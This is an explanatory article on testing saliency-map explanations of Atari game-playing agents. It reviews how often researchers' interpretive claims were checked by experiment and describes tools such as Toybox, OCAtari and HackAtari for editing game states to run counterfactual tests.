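# Testing Atari saliency maps by changing the game

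## What does a saliency map of an Atari agent show?

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image to mark the parts that most influence a neural network's output. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, whose output is a label such as "dog" or "car". They later applied it to agents, which are trained programs that receive screen images from a video game and choose joystick actions. They usually tested it on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. In these games, the map marks the regions of the screen that most affect the agent's output at a given moment.

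Researchers have often treated saliency maps as explanations of an agent's behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested some of these explanations by rearranging the games and recomputing the maps. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent, but not for explaining its behaviour.

The maps have stayed popular all the same. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of these, 54 explain an agent's choice of action by how important different features of its input are, and 32 of those use saliency maps. Most of the saliency experiments used Atari games. Saulières calls the approach "fashionable" and does not attempt to list every example.

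### The agent

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program through rewards. At each time step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and gets a numerical reward $r_t$ along with the next state. In an Atari game, as Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, set it out, the state is the screen image, the action is a joystick movement or button press, and the reward is the change in the score. (The *game state* is something else: the variables inside the game program, such as the positions of objects, from which the program draws each image. The agent gets only the image.)

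The agent's policy is its mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Training aims at a policy that earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau-t} r_\tau$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the setting Atrey and colleagues used, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of a point scored immediately. The state value $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The distinction matters because one of the saliency methods requires Q-values, which the agent that Atrey and colleagues tested does not produce.

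That agent learned by A2C, short for advantage actor-critic. An actor-critic network has two outputs. The "actor" part gives one number per action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A higher logit means a more probable action. The "critic" outputs a single estimate of the state value, which serves as a baseline during training. If an action turns out better than this estimate (a positive advantage), the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar states, and less probable if it turns out worse. The critic does not directly influence which action is chosen.

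Both outputs come from one convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns and combines them over several layers. Atrey and colleagues trained theirs for 40 million iterations with the default settings of OpenAI Baselines, a public code library. Its input is a short stack of recent frames, which lets it detect motion, and it has no memory of earlier frames. The training doesn't label objects such as balls or enemies. The network's representations are learned from pixels and rewards, so they may not match the objects a person would list.

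### Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player scores points. The player starts with five lives and loses one each time they miss the ball. Researchers usually run the game in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which uses an emulator to run the original Atari games. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page in the ALE documentation lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), right and left.

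Good Breakout players make a hole in the wall, which researchers call a tunnel. Atari explained why in the manual for the arcade version. Once the ball goes through an opening, it rebounds between the back boundary and the rear bricks, which are worth the most, and does not return to the paddle until it comes back out through an opening. On the arcade machine, a brick in the front two rows scored 1 point and a brick in the back two rows scored 7. Trained agents often make tunnels too, and "the agent has learned to aim at tunnels" is probably the best-known claim that anyone has supported with a saliency map of an Atari game.

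Amidar is less familiar. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes it as very similar to Pac-Man but with simpler rules. The player moves along a grid of lines that form boxes, colouring the lines along the way. According to the manual for Parker Brothers' Atari 2600 version, a horizontal line earns 1 to 6 points, depending on its length, a vertical line earns 1, and a box with all four sides coloured earns 50. Five enemies patrol the grid in the first round. The player loses a life by touching one, and can't outrun them in a straight line because they move faster. A button, which researchers usually call "jump", briefly turns the enemies into harmless shadows that the player can pass through. It works four times per life. ALE offers ten actions, according to the Farama Foundation's *Amidar* page: do nothing, press the button, move in one of four directions, or move and press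 the button together.

The score stays on screen at the bottom right throughout the game. A human player can ignore it when deciding where to go next. An agent doesn't need to read it either, because the learning algorithm receives the reward as a separate number. But the digits are part of the image the network receives, and they change during the game, so the network could come to depend on them.

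### Three ways to compute saliency

Jacobian saliency is the oldest of the three methods that Atrey and colleagues tested. They credit Wang and colleagues (2016) with extending it from image classifiers to reinforcement learning. The idea is to ask how fast an output would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. A network's output is a complicated function $f$ of its input $x$, but close to a particular input $x_0$ a straight-line approximation will do:

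$$f(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ corresponds to one pixel. To make the map, one runs the frames through the network, picks an output, works backwards through the layers to get its derivative with respect to every pixel, and plots the sizes of the derivatives. The derivatives of all the outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives the map its name. For an A2C agent, the outputs are the logits and the input is the stack of frames.

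A Jacobian map is quick to compute and has an exact meaning, but it is hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) wrote that these maps are generally poor because shifting an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something that no longer resembles a real frame. A derivative also describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be close to zero for a pixel on the ball even if removing the whole ball would change the output a great deal.

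Greydanus and colleagues proposed perturbation saliency as an improvement. Their method blurs a small region of the frame and records how much the output moves. For a frame $I_t$ and a point $(i,j)$ on it, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t,\sigma_A) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$ is a copy of the whole frame, blurred with a width $\sigma_A$ of 3 pixels. The mask $M(i,j)$ has weights between 0 and 1, which peak at $(i,j)$ and fall off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is mostly the blurred copy near $(i,j)$ and the original frame far from it. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur over a simpler grey square because a square adds new edges and a new colour that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong just spreads it out, which makes its position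 less certain.

The next step is to run the network on both versions and compare the logits, written $\pi_u$:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

$I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to the present one, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. Their agents, unlike the one Atrey and colleagues tested, had a recurrent memory that carried over information from earlier frames. Replacing the logits with the critic's estimate in the same formula gives a second map, for value. They computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which required 256 blurred copies of each 80-by-80 frame, and stretched the result to the size of the screen. Blue marks saliency for the actor and red for the critic.

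There is decent evidence that this method has some fidelity, meaning that the map reflects what the output depends on. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint" pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the action an expert agent would most probably take. They trained one set of agents to imitate the expert with these hints, and a control set with random values in place of the hints. They could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games they tried, and highlighted the hint pixels for the agents with real hints. A method that failed this test would be worthless, but the test was an easy one, since the researchers had put the crucial pixels there themselves and knew where to look.

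Object saliency, from Iyer and colleagues, works on whole objects instead of pixels. A program first finds the objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and marking the places where it fits. It then covers one object at a time with the background colour and computes

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the frame with the object covered and $a$ is the action the agent chose. Suppose the Q-value of moving right is 10 with a ghost on screen and 13 with the ghost covered. Then $w$ is −3, and Iyer and colleagues would call the ghost a "bad" object, since the expected return rises without it. A positive $w$ marks a "good" one.

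An A2C agent outputs one value for the state and a logit for each action, but no Q-values to subtract. Atrey and colleagues describe saliency in general as the difference in logits between the original and the altered image, which can be calculated for any agent with a policy output. But the labels "good" and "bad" no longer apply, because a logit is not a prediction of points.

Object maps are easier to look at, but it is less clear how much people can learn from them. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, each followed by three frames of an object saliency map, and asked whether the map came from that clip. Half of the maps did. The participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

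Other researchers build the map into the network with an attention mechanism that weights parts of the image as the agent plays. Saulières counts 15 works of this kind, 10 that perturb the image (including by masking objects), and 7 that use gradients.

### What the number means

Suppose an agent has three actions: left, stay and right. On one frame its logits are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, so it will most probably go right. Blurring region A of the screen changes the logits to 1.2, 0.5 and 1.0, which are changes of 0.2, 0 and −1.0. The squares of these changes add up to 1.04, and half of that gives a perturbation saliency of 0.52. Regions B and C, blurred separately, get the same score.

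| Frame | Logits (left, stay, right) | Probabilities | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0, 0.5, 2.0 | 23%, 14%, 63% | – |
| Region A blurred | 1.2, 0.5, 1.0 | 43%, 21%, 35% | 0.52 |
| Region B blurred | 1.0, 0.5, 3.02 | 11%, 7%, 82% | 0.52 |
| Region C blurred | 1.59, 1.09, 2.59 | 23%, 14%, 63% | 0.52 |

On the map all three regions would be equally bright. Yet blurring A makes left the most probable action, blurring B makes the agent more likely to go right than before, and blurring C does nothing to its behaviour at all, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and here all three rose by the same amount. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did, and this is the price. (SARFA, a method from 2020, tries to count only changes that bear on the chosen action.)

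So the score measures how sensitive the network's output is, at this frame, to this kind of change. Blurring the middle of a large patch of a single colour doesn't change the image, so perturbation saliency there is zero, even if the network depends heavily on the patch. Covering the same patch with the background colour could give a large score. Both results are correct, because the two methods change the image in different ways.

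The score also applies to a location, not a concept. If the map is bright over a tunnel in Breakout, the network may represent tunnels as such, or it may respond to brick edges in that corner of the screen or to a pattern of missing bricks that came up often in training. A single map would look much the same in each case. Atrey and colleagues similarly note that saliency methods were not designed to formalise an idea like "aiming".

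Aiming also takes many frames. The agent has to move the paddle into place, meet the ball at a suitable angle, and do so again when the ball comes back, and each action changes the images that follow. A saliency score compares two outputs at one moment, so it doesn't measure what happens later in the game. A video of the maps covers more moments, but each map is still a comparison at one moment, and the viewer has to supply the strategy that connects them. Greydanus and colleagues, who were enthusiastic about their maps, wrote that satisfying explanations of these agents would take "not one, but many techniques".

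## What did researchers conclude from saliency maps, and how often did they check?

Before running any experiments, Atrey and colleagues reviewed what other researchers had concluded from saliency maps. They screened 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of map: the Jacobian, perturbation and object maps described above, and maps taken from a network's own attention mechanism. Eleven of these papers used a map as evidence for a claim about how an agent plays. Atrey and colleagues copied out 46 such claims and recorded whether each one explains the agent's behaviour and whether anyone tested the explanation with an experiment.

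| Type of map | Treats bright areas as the agent's focus | Explains behaviour | Comes with an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 (87%) | 3 (7%) |

Some researchers already had an explanation for the agent's behavior and used the saliency map to support it. Others started from the map and proposed something the agent might have learned that would explain both the highlighted regions and how it played. Both groups usually didn't test their explanations.

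### Five claims and what would refute them

Greydanus and colleagues based their account of strong agents on saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long. They wrote that their Breakout agent enters and exits a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. At one point the critic's map was faint, but 20 frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. As a description of the maps, the claim is easy to test by looking for tunnels where the brightness builds up slowly or flickers. But the word "mode" suggests that the agent also plays differently while the patch is bright. One could test that by comparing where the ball hits the wall before and after the switch. If there is no difference, the mode exists only in the map, which is possible because the critic doesn't choose the actions.

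Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. While the ball was on its way, the saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and very little else, "not even the ball". Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by using a precise series of actions it had learned would work against this one opponent. This is a good claim because it makes a testable prediction, that the agent will fail if the opponent moves a little differently. Atrey and colleagues record no test of it. The ball may also have been dim because the method blurs only the latest frame, and the agent could have used its memory of earlier frames to predict where the ball was going.

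In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, showed three saliency maps of scenes with a diver. They wrote that in the first, the network notices the diver, but the diver is "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". In the second, they wrote, it notices both the diver and an enemy, and in the third it misses the diver. Atrey and colleagues use the first interpretation as their example of a claim that nobody could refute, because it is unclear what would count as evidence against a "misunderstanding".

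That seems a little harsh, since the claim is easy to repair. One could make two scenes that are identical except that one has a diver where the other has an enemy, and compare how often the agent fires. If it fires much less at the diver, it does not treat divers as enemies. Zahavy and colleagues did observe that the agent's value estimates didn't rise when there was a diver to collect or one already on board. This suggests that the agent hadn't learned what divers are worth, but it could have failed to learn that without mistaking them for enemies.

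The remaining two examples come from *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018). They built a network with two "gazes", each of which picks out a region of the screen that matters most to the Q-values. In Enduro, a racing game, the player must pass a set number of cars each day. When 13 cars remained, one gaze moved from the road to the board that shows the count. Yang and colleagues wrote that the agent "celebrates" in advance. In their list, Atrey and colleagues omit the quotation marks, which are in the original, and a later remark that the agent's policy did not noticeably change.

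That remark makes the claim more modest but also harder to refute, because if celebrating makes no difference to the driving, nothing about the driving can count against the claim. One can still test the smaller claim that the gaze moves because the agent has detected the low count. To do so, one would set the board to 13 early in the day. If the gaze stays on the road, the low number is not enough to move it.

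Yang and colleagues make a better claim about what the agent does after it has passed enough cars. It earns nothing more until the next day, so it stops driving, then starts again shortly before morning. They say the agent recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains, and gets up to speed early. This claim names a cue, what the agent has learned about it, and the resulting behaviour, which Atrey and colleagues later say every such claim should include. One could test this by showing the dawn colours in the middle of the night. If the agent stays parked, the colours alone don't make it start driving.

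### Three faults

Atrey and colleagues name three general problems with these claims: they are subjective, some are unfalsifiable, and cognitive biases shape them.

The claims are subjective because there is no agreed procedure for inferring an agent's strategy from a saliency map. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) watched two versions of their agent dig tunnels in Breakout. In one version, the attention settled on the end of the finished tunnel, which they took to suggest that the model "sees shooting the ball through the tunnel as a good strategy". In the other, the attention stayed on the upper part of the screen, and they speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and was just hitting the places where it had already broken through. Both interpretations are reasonable, but nothing in the maps seems to rule out swapping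 them.

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would show it to be false. Most of the claims in the list are falsifiable, and the problem is that nobody tested them. The claims about the diver and the early celebration come close to being unfalsifiable because of the researchers' wording, but each contains a testable claim once that wording is removed.

Atrey and colleagues draw on cognitive science for their point about bias. People learn a video game by sorting what they see into kinds of object and working out which objects affect which. Atrey and colleagues think that researchers carry this habit over to the agent, expecting a bright patch to match a concept such as "ball" or "paddle" and the relations between patches to match a strategy such as aiming. The survey doesn't measure this bias, which would take a different kind of study. Still, descriptions such as celebrating,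 "slacking" and "prepping" (the last two also from Yang and colleagues) fit their explanation fairly well.

Many researchers hedged, writing that a map "suggests" something or that they "speculate". Zahavy and colleagues believed that their Breakout agent relied on the pixels of the displayed score, and they proposed testing this by training an agent that doesn't receive those pixels. The survey counts such guesses the same way as flat assertions.

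### The three claims with experiments

Two of the three are from *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018). Their network stores 20 "keys" for each action. A key is a point in the network's internal space with a fixed return attached, and the network estimates a Q-value by comparing the current screen with the keys. Another part of the network can turn a key back into a picture. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures showed yellow blobs in various places. Annasamy and Sycara took the blobs to be Pac-Man and guessed that the agent had memorised positions from training and what to do in each.

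The researchers tested this by leaving an extra pellet right next to a path that the agent had followed in training. An agent that understood pellets should make the short detour to eat it. Their agent ignored the pellet and repeated its moves from training. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which cleared a roughly triangular formation of aliens. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear the aliens.

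Both results are what we would expect from memorisation, and either could have been different. But these are a few hand-made examples with no success rates, and an agent might skip a pellet because it places little value on it. A more systematic check gave weaker support. Annasamy and Sycara chose actions by comparing each screen with the decoded pictures, and counted how often this gave the action the agent took. They wrote that agreement of 80–90% would suggest memorisation. The best figure was about 31%, against 11% for random choice, although poor pictures may partly explain why it fell short of 80%.

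In the third experiment, from *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained a model to generate game screens, then searched for screens on which the agent gives a chosen action a high Q-value. In Seaquest, many of these screens showed the submarine almost out of oxygen. The only sensible action at that point is to go up, but low-oxygen screens appeared for every other action too. They concluded that the agent had not understood the importance of resurfacing. If so, it should often suffocate. When they let the agent play several games, suffocation was the main cause of death, ahead of collisions with enemies. They don't report how many games or deaths there were. The result confirms that the agent has a serious weakness, though it might suffocate for other reasons, such as surfacing too late.

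### How much weight can the 7% bear?

None of these three claims seems to have started from a saliency map. Annasamy and Sycara got their ideas from the decoded keys, although the survey lists both of their claims under object saliency. Rupprecht and colleagues call their approach "fundamentally different" from saliency methods. They used saliency only to make their image generator reproduce small details such as the ball, and wrote that they were not using it to explain the agent. Without these three, the survey has 43 claims, none of which has an experiment.

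However, the survey missed a test. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) reported that their agent's attention falls on the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. To check that the agent acts on what it attends to, they pasted a fish into the Seaquest screen at a time and place where none appears in training. The attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. The shots could not destroy the fish, which was only pixels, and the agent turned back and fired again. In another test, they set all the weak attention weights to zero, and the agent's scores in four games held up. The survey lists six claims from this paper and marks them all as having no experiment. The fish test covers only part of one claim, and the others remain untested, including the claim that the agent sets "trip-wires" for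 approaching bullets. But it is a better example of testing a claim from a map than any of the three the survey counts.

The 46 claims are not independent. Yang and colleagues made 17 of them (37%), and seven of those describe frames from a single figure about Ms. Pac-Man. These 17 also make up most of the 21 claims in the Jacobian row, although the paper's maps show the gradient of the network's internal importance scores, not of its output as ordinary Jacobian maps do. Without this paper, the share of claims with an experiment rises to 3 in 29, or 10%. Of the 11 papers, 2 include an experiment, or 3 counting Mott and colleagues.

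The selection was narrow too. Atrey and colleagues describe their pool as recent conference papers, but only six of the 11 had appeared at a conference. They left out several saliency methods tied to particular models. They also don't mention having a second reader code the claims independently, which would have helped, because the coding has some slips. For example, they present the claim about score pixels in Breakout as an explanation of behaviour in the main text, but mark it as offering none in the appendix.

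The count also leaves out tests of the methods themselves. Besides the hint-pixel experiment, Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the hints. Without saliency maps, 48% thought this agent had the more robust strategy and 35% chose the other one. With the maps, 26% chose the agent that relied on the hints and 58% chose the other. So people can draw a correct conclusion from a saliency map, at least when the agent depends on something as conspicuous as a row of coloured dots.

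The exact figure of 7% is therefore rather uncertain. The broader finding is more reliable, since every reasonable way of counting claims gives a tenth or less.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count on newer papers, and the old figure is now cited less precisely. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite it as showing that "only 7% of interpretability claims were experimentally verified". Atrey and colleagues surveyed only claims about saliency maps of game-playing agents. "Verified" also suggests that the claims passed a test, but the survey recorded only whether they were tested.

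Researchers have continued to interpret saliency maps this way. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) states in a caption, based on a gradient map, that a Seaquest agent "also recognizes the divers". *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) describes agents whose attention moves to the oxygen gauge when the oxygen runs out, and infers that they "correctly recognize the need to replenish oxygen". Counting how often those agents suffocate would test this inference directly.

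## How can a researcher change the state of an Atari game?

Some of the tests suggested above, such as showing Yang and colleagues' Enduro agent the colours of dawn at night, would require changing the game itself. ALE has no command for this, and adding one is harder than it sounds.

### Why the original games resist editing

ALE runs the program from the original cartridge. The source code isn't available, so researchers have the machine code without the names and comments that would explain it. A running game keeps its state in 128 bytes of memory. ALE supplies these bytes along with the screen image, but no list of what each byte means. ALE's designers found where each game keeps the score, since they needed it for the reward, but researchers have to work out the rest themselves.

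The bytes are hard to read because some games pack an object's type, its orientation and part of its position into a single byte, as *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) reports. The memory also doesn't contain the picture. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) explains that the console has no frame buffer, and that its processor sends shapes and colours to a graphics chip while the television is drawing each line. To change the picture from inside the game, a researcher has to find the bytes that the program reads when it draws.

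John Foley, Tosch and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their hypotheses about Breakout agents were untestable in ALE "without significant time invested into reverse-engineering RAM locations". A year later, Tosch and colleagues called such experiments impossible in ALE. The 2018 claim has held up better, because other researchers later did the reverse-engineering.

### Toybox

The Massachusetts group instead rewrote the games as Toybox. Toybox is in Rust, a fast compiled language, and researchers control it from Python. It and ALE both use the OpenAI Gym interface, so the same training code runs on either.

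Each game has two main data structures. The Config holds settings that normally stay fixed from the start of an episode, and the State holds anything that can change between frames. A researcher can pause the game at any point, export the State, edit it, and resume from the edited version without writing any Rust.

Tosch and colleagues print the code for one edit, which replaces the enemies in Amidar with enemies that chase the player:

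1. Export the Config, which arrives as JSON, a text format in which every value has a label.
2. Find the label "enemies" and replace its contents with an empty list.
3. Add five new enemies of the type "EnemyTargetPlayer", each with a starting position and direction.
4. Write the Config back to the game.
5. Reset the game, so that a new episode begins with the new enemies.
6. Let the trained agent play as usual, and record what happens.

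The agent's network stays the same throughout, so any difference in how it plays comes from the enemies (or from chance, which is why the code runs many trials).

An edit to the State works in the same way but takes effect mid-game. A researcher could pause Breakout, shift the bricks sideways without moving the ball or paddle, and redraw the screen. The frames before and after the edit then differ in one known respect, as a test of a saliency map requires.

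The agent's input is a stack of recent frames, and right after a researcher moves the bricks, only the newest frame shows them in their new place. Unless the researcher also redraws the older frames or lets the game run for a moment, the agent gets a sequence in which the bricks jump, which never happens in play.

The game may also undo the edit. Toybox's standard Amidar enemies follow a lookup table of positions, so if a researcher moves one, it jumps to the next position in the table. To move it permanently, the researcher also has to change its movement rule, as in the example above.

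Toybox's makers used edits like these to vary the ball's launch angle, build nearly complete tunnels and change how enemies move. Atrey and colleagues used such edits to test saliency maps.

### How close is Toybox to the original?

Training takes tens of millions of frames, so a slow copy would be of little use. Tosch and colleagues timed both versions on a MacBook Air, first directly and then through OpenAI Gym. The figures are in thousands of frames per second.

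| Game | ALE, direct | Toybox, direct | ALE, through Gym | Toybox, through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

When agents are trained through Gym, Toybox is about twice as fast for Breakout and Amidar, and a third faster for Space Invaders. These figures, on the right, matter more to Gym users than the direct ones.

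Showing that the reimplementation is the same game as the original is harder. Tosch and colleagues fed identical sequences of actions to both versions and found that the screens looked very similar but did not match exactly. They had not expected an exact match, because without the source code they had to work from observation and a few informal descriptions, some of them wrong (Atari's Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist). They also asked Atari enthusiasts for feedback, but didn't consider human judgement sufficient, because people and neural networks are confused by different things.

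Tosch and colleagues mainly checked whether agents do about as well in Toybox as in the original games. For each game, they trained thirty agents for 50 million steps each, using three algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO) with ten random seeds per algorithm. Each agent then played thirty games. If Toybox is a good copy, the scores should be similar in both versions and the agents should rank in much the same order. The researchers found that the scores were "sufficiently similar" and the rankings roughly equivalent.

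This check is sensible but lenient. They give no correlation between the rankings, so "roughly" is a judgement from a chart. They couldn't compare the scores for Space Invaders, because Toybox has only the first level and they had no way to detect when ALE moved on to the next. Their version of that game was also rather easy. An agent that pressed buttons at random could do fairly well, so the game would be a poor choice for testing claims about strategy.

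Agents can also rank the same on two games that differ in ways that affect a saliency map. The Atari console can't draw all of Amidar's enemies at once, so it leaves some out of each frame. In the screenshots that Tosch and colleagues compare, the ALE frame seems to be missing an enemy for this reason. Blurring can't show whether an agent depends on an enemy that isn't in the picture, but the usual preprocessing reduces this problem by merging neighbouring frames.

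The enemies' movement is even less certain. Tosch and colleagues watched the game and concluded that the enemies travel in fixed loops, but the usual account is that an enemy moves diagonally and reverses direction at the edges of the board. If the usual account is right, agents trained in Toybox have learned to deal with enemies that move differently from those in ALE.

This matters little for an agent that both trains and plays in Toybox, since the same program produces everything it sees. It matters more for claims that other researchers have made about agents trained in ALE, because those agents can't simply be moved into Toybox and tested there. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), who rewrote many more Atari games in *JAXtari*, report that small differences in implementation prevent agents from transferring directly between independent versions of a game. So a Toybox experiment tests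 such a claim on a similar agent rather than the original one.

### Changing only the picture

The easiest way to make a counterfactual frame is to edit the pixels of an existing one. This works for any game and requires no knowledge of the program. Perturbation saliency and object saliency both edit pixels, as did Mott and colleagues when they pasted a fish into Seaquest.

The drawback of editing the image is that the game's state stays the same, which is why the fish is indestructible. Atrey and colleagues add that such edits are not "naturalistic". They can produce images that the game would never draw, and the network's response to those images may not mean much. For example, if blurring the ball changes the output a lot, this could be because the ball's position matters or because the network was never trained on a blurred ball.

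The objection doesn't apply to every pixel edit. Painting over a single brick in Breakout with the background colour should produce the same frame that the game would draw without that brick. That is good enough for one saliency map. The edit differs from removing the brick only when play continues, because the ball still bounces off the brick that is no longer visible.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used a neural network to draw the whole frame. They looked for the smallest change to a frame that would make the agent choose a different action. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the original frame, and the network redraws the scene without one of the enemies to make the agent move right.

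The method works on the agent's internal numbers first and on the picture afterwards. The agent's network turns a frame $s$ into a list of 256 numbers, $A(s)$, and its last layer turns these into action probabilities $\pi$. Olson and colleagues train an encoder $E_w$ to compress this list and a decoder $D_w$ to restore it. They then look for a compressed list $z_w$ that is close to the original but makes the new action $a'$ more probable:

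$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w}\Big\{\lVert z_w - E_w(A(s))\rVert_2^2 + \log\big(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\big)\Big\}$$

The first term grows as $z_w$ moves away from the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. The solution gives new action probabilities, which go to another network, the generator, along with a 16-number summary of the original frame. Training removes from this summary, as far as possible, anything that would reveal the agent's action. The generator therefore has to use the action probabilities to draw the parts of the frame related to the action, so changing the probabilities changes those parts.

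The method doesn't give a researcher the control needed to test a claim. The researcher can choose the new action but can't move the tunnel three columns to the left, for example, and the generator may change several things at once. The pictures are also not always faithful to the game, especially for small objects. Olson and colleagues had to adjust the training to keep the bullets from disappearing.

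A more basic weakness is that the search checks the agent's preference using the internal numbers, not the finished picture, because the agent needs four frames as input and the generator draws only one. The generated frame is therefore an informed guess at one that would change the agent's choice of action.

These generated frames seem to help people. Olson and colleagues asked non-experts to say which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship. Participants did better with generated frames than with no explanation. They also did better than participants who were shown real frames. To find those real frames, the researchers searched 25 million recorded ones for the closest match on which the agent took the other action. The real frames were always faithful to the game, but some were not very close to the original, even with so many to choose from.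 None of this tests a saliency map, though Olson and colleagues do make highlights that look like one by marking where the original and generated frames differ.

### Editing the emulator's memory

Memory edits change the real game, so an agent trained in ALE can play the altered version directly. The difficulty is finding the right bytes to edit.

To build OCAtari, Delfosse and colleagues had people and programs play the games while a simple vision program tracked the objects by colour. They looked for correlations between each object's properties and each of the 128 bytes of memory. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched what happened on the screen. By 2023 they could read objects from the memory of 44 games. The package also includes a command for writing to memory.

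*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used this map of the memory to change the games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. For other changes, a researcher has to work out which byte to write to. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle appears in both byte 21 and byte 50. Writing to byte 21 moves the paddle, but writing to byte 50 does nothing because the program overwrites it at the next step. This is the same problem as with Amidar's lookup table, except that here nobody has the code to see why it happens.

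HackAtari began with 50 variations on 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 224 variations on over 33 games. But HackAtari can't change anything that the game doesn't keep in memory. In Kangaroo, for example, it can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders, whose positions are fixed in the program.

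Researchers have used memory edits in Pong to check an interpretation of saliency maps. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that saliency maps of standard agents highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a competent player. But the agents did much worse when the researchers made the opponent invisible or changed how it moved.

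HackAtari's "Lazy Enemy" version of Pong makes the opponent stand still after it returns the ball, by writing the opponent's old position back into memory whenever the ball is heading for the agent. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and runs from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents that trained against the lazy opponent averaged 18.1, so the new version isn't harder to learn. Human players scored −13.7 in the ordinary game and −12.2 against the lazy opponent, so they did no worse, but there may have been as few as three of them and they were already losing heavily in the ordinary game.

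The saliency maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, so they did not fail here. But a researcher who saw the bright ball could wrongly conclude that the agent mainly follows it, and only changing the game exposed that mistake. This is also close to the test needed to check Greydanus and colleagues' claim about their Pong agent. The result fits their prediction, though it comes from different agents.

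The evidence in Pong is a drop in score. Atrey and colleagues' tests also recompute the saliency map on the altered frame. Beylier and colleagues instead trained 50 agents on each of their custom versions of Pong and compared which objects the saliency maps highlighted most. That shows how training affects the maps, but not whether a particular agent's map means what it seems to.

### The 2026 rewrites

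Rewriting a game by hand takes a lot of work, which helps explain why Toybox has only three games. AI coding agents may reduce that work. Maier and colleagues used them to write large parts of two complete copies of the Atari console, which took about 137 hours of active work. In all 64 games they tried, both copies exactly matched a reference emulator's memory and screen on every frame of the test runs.

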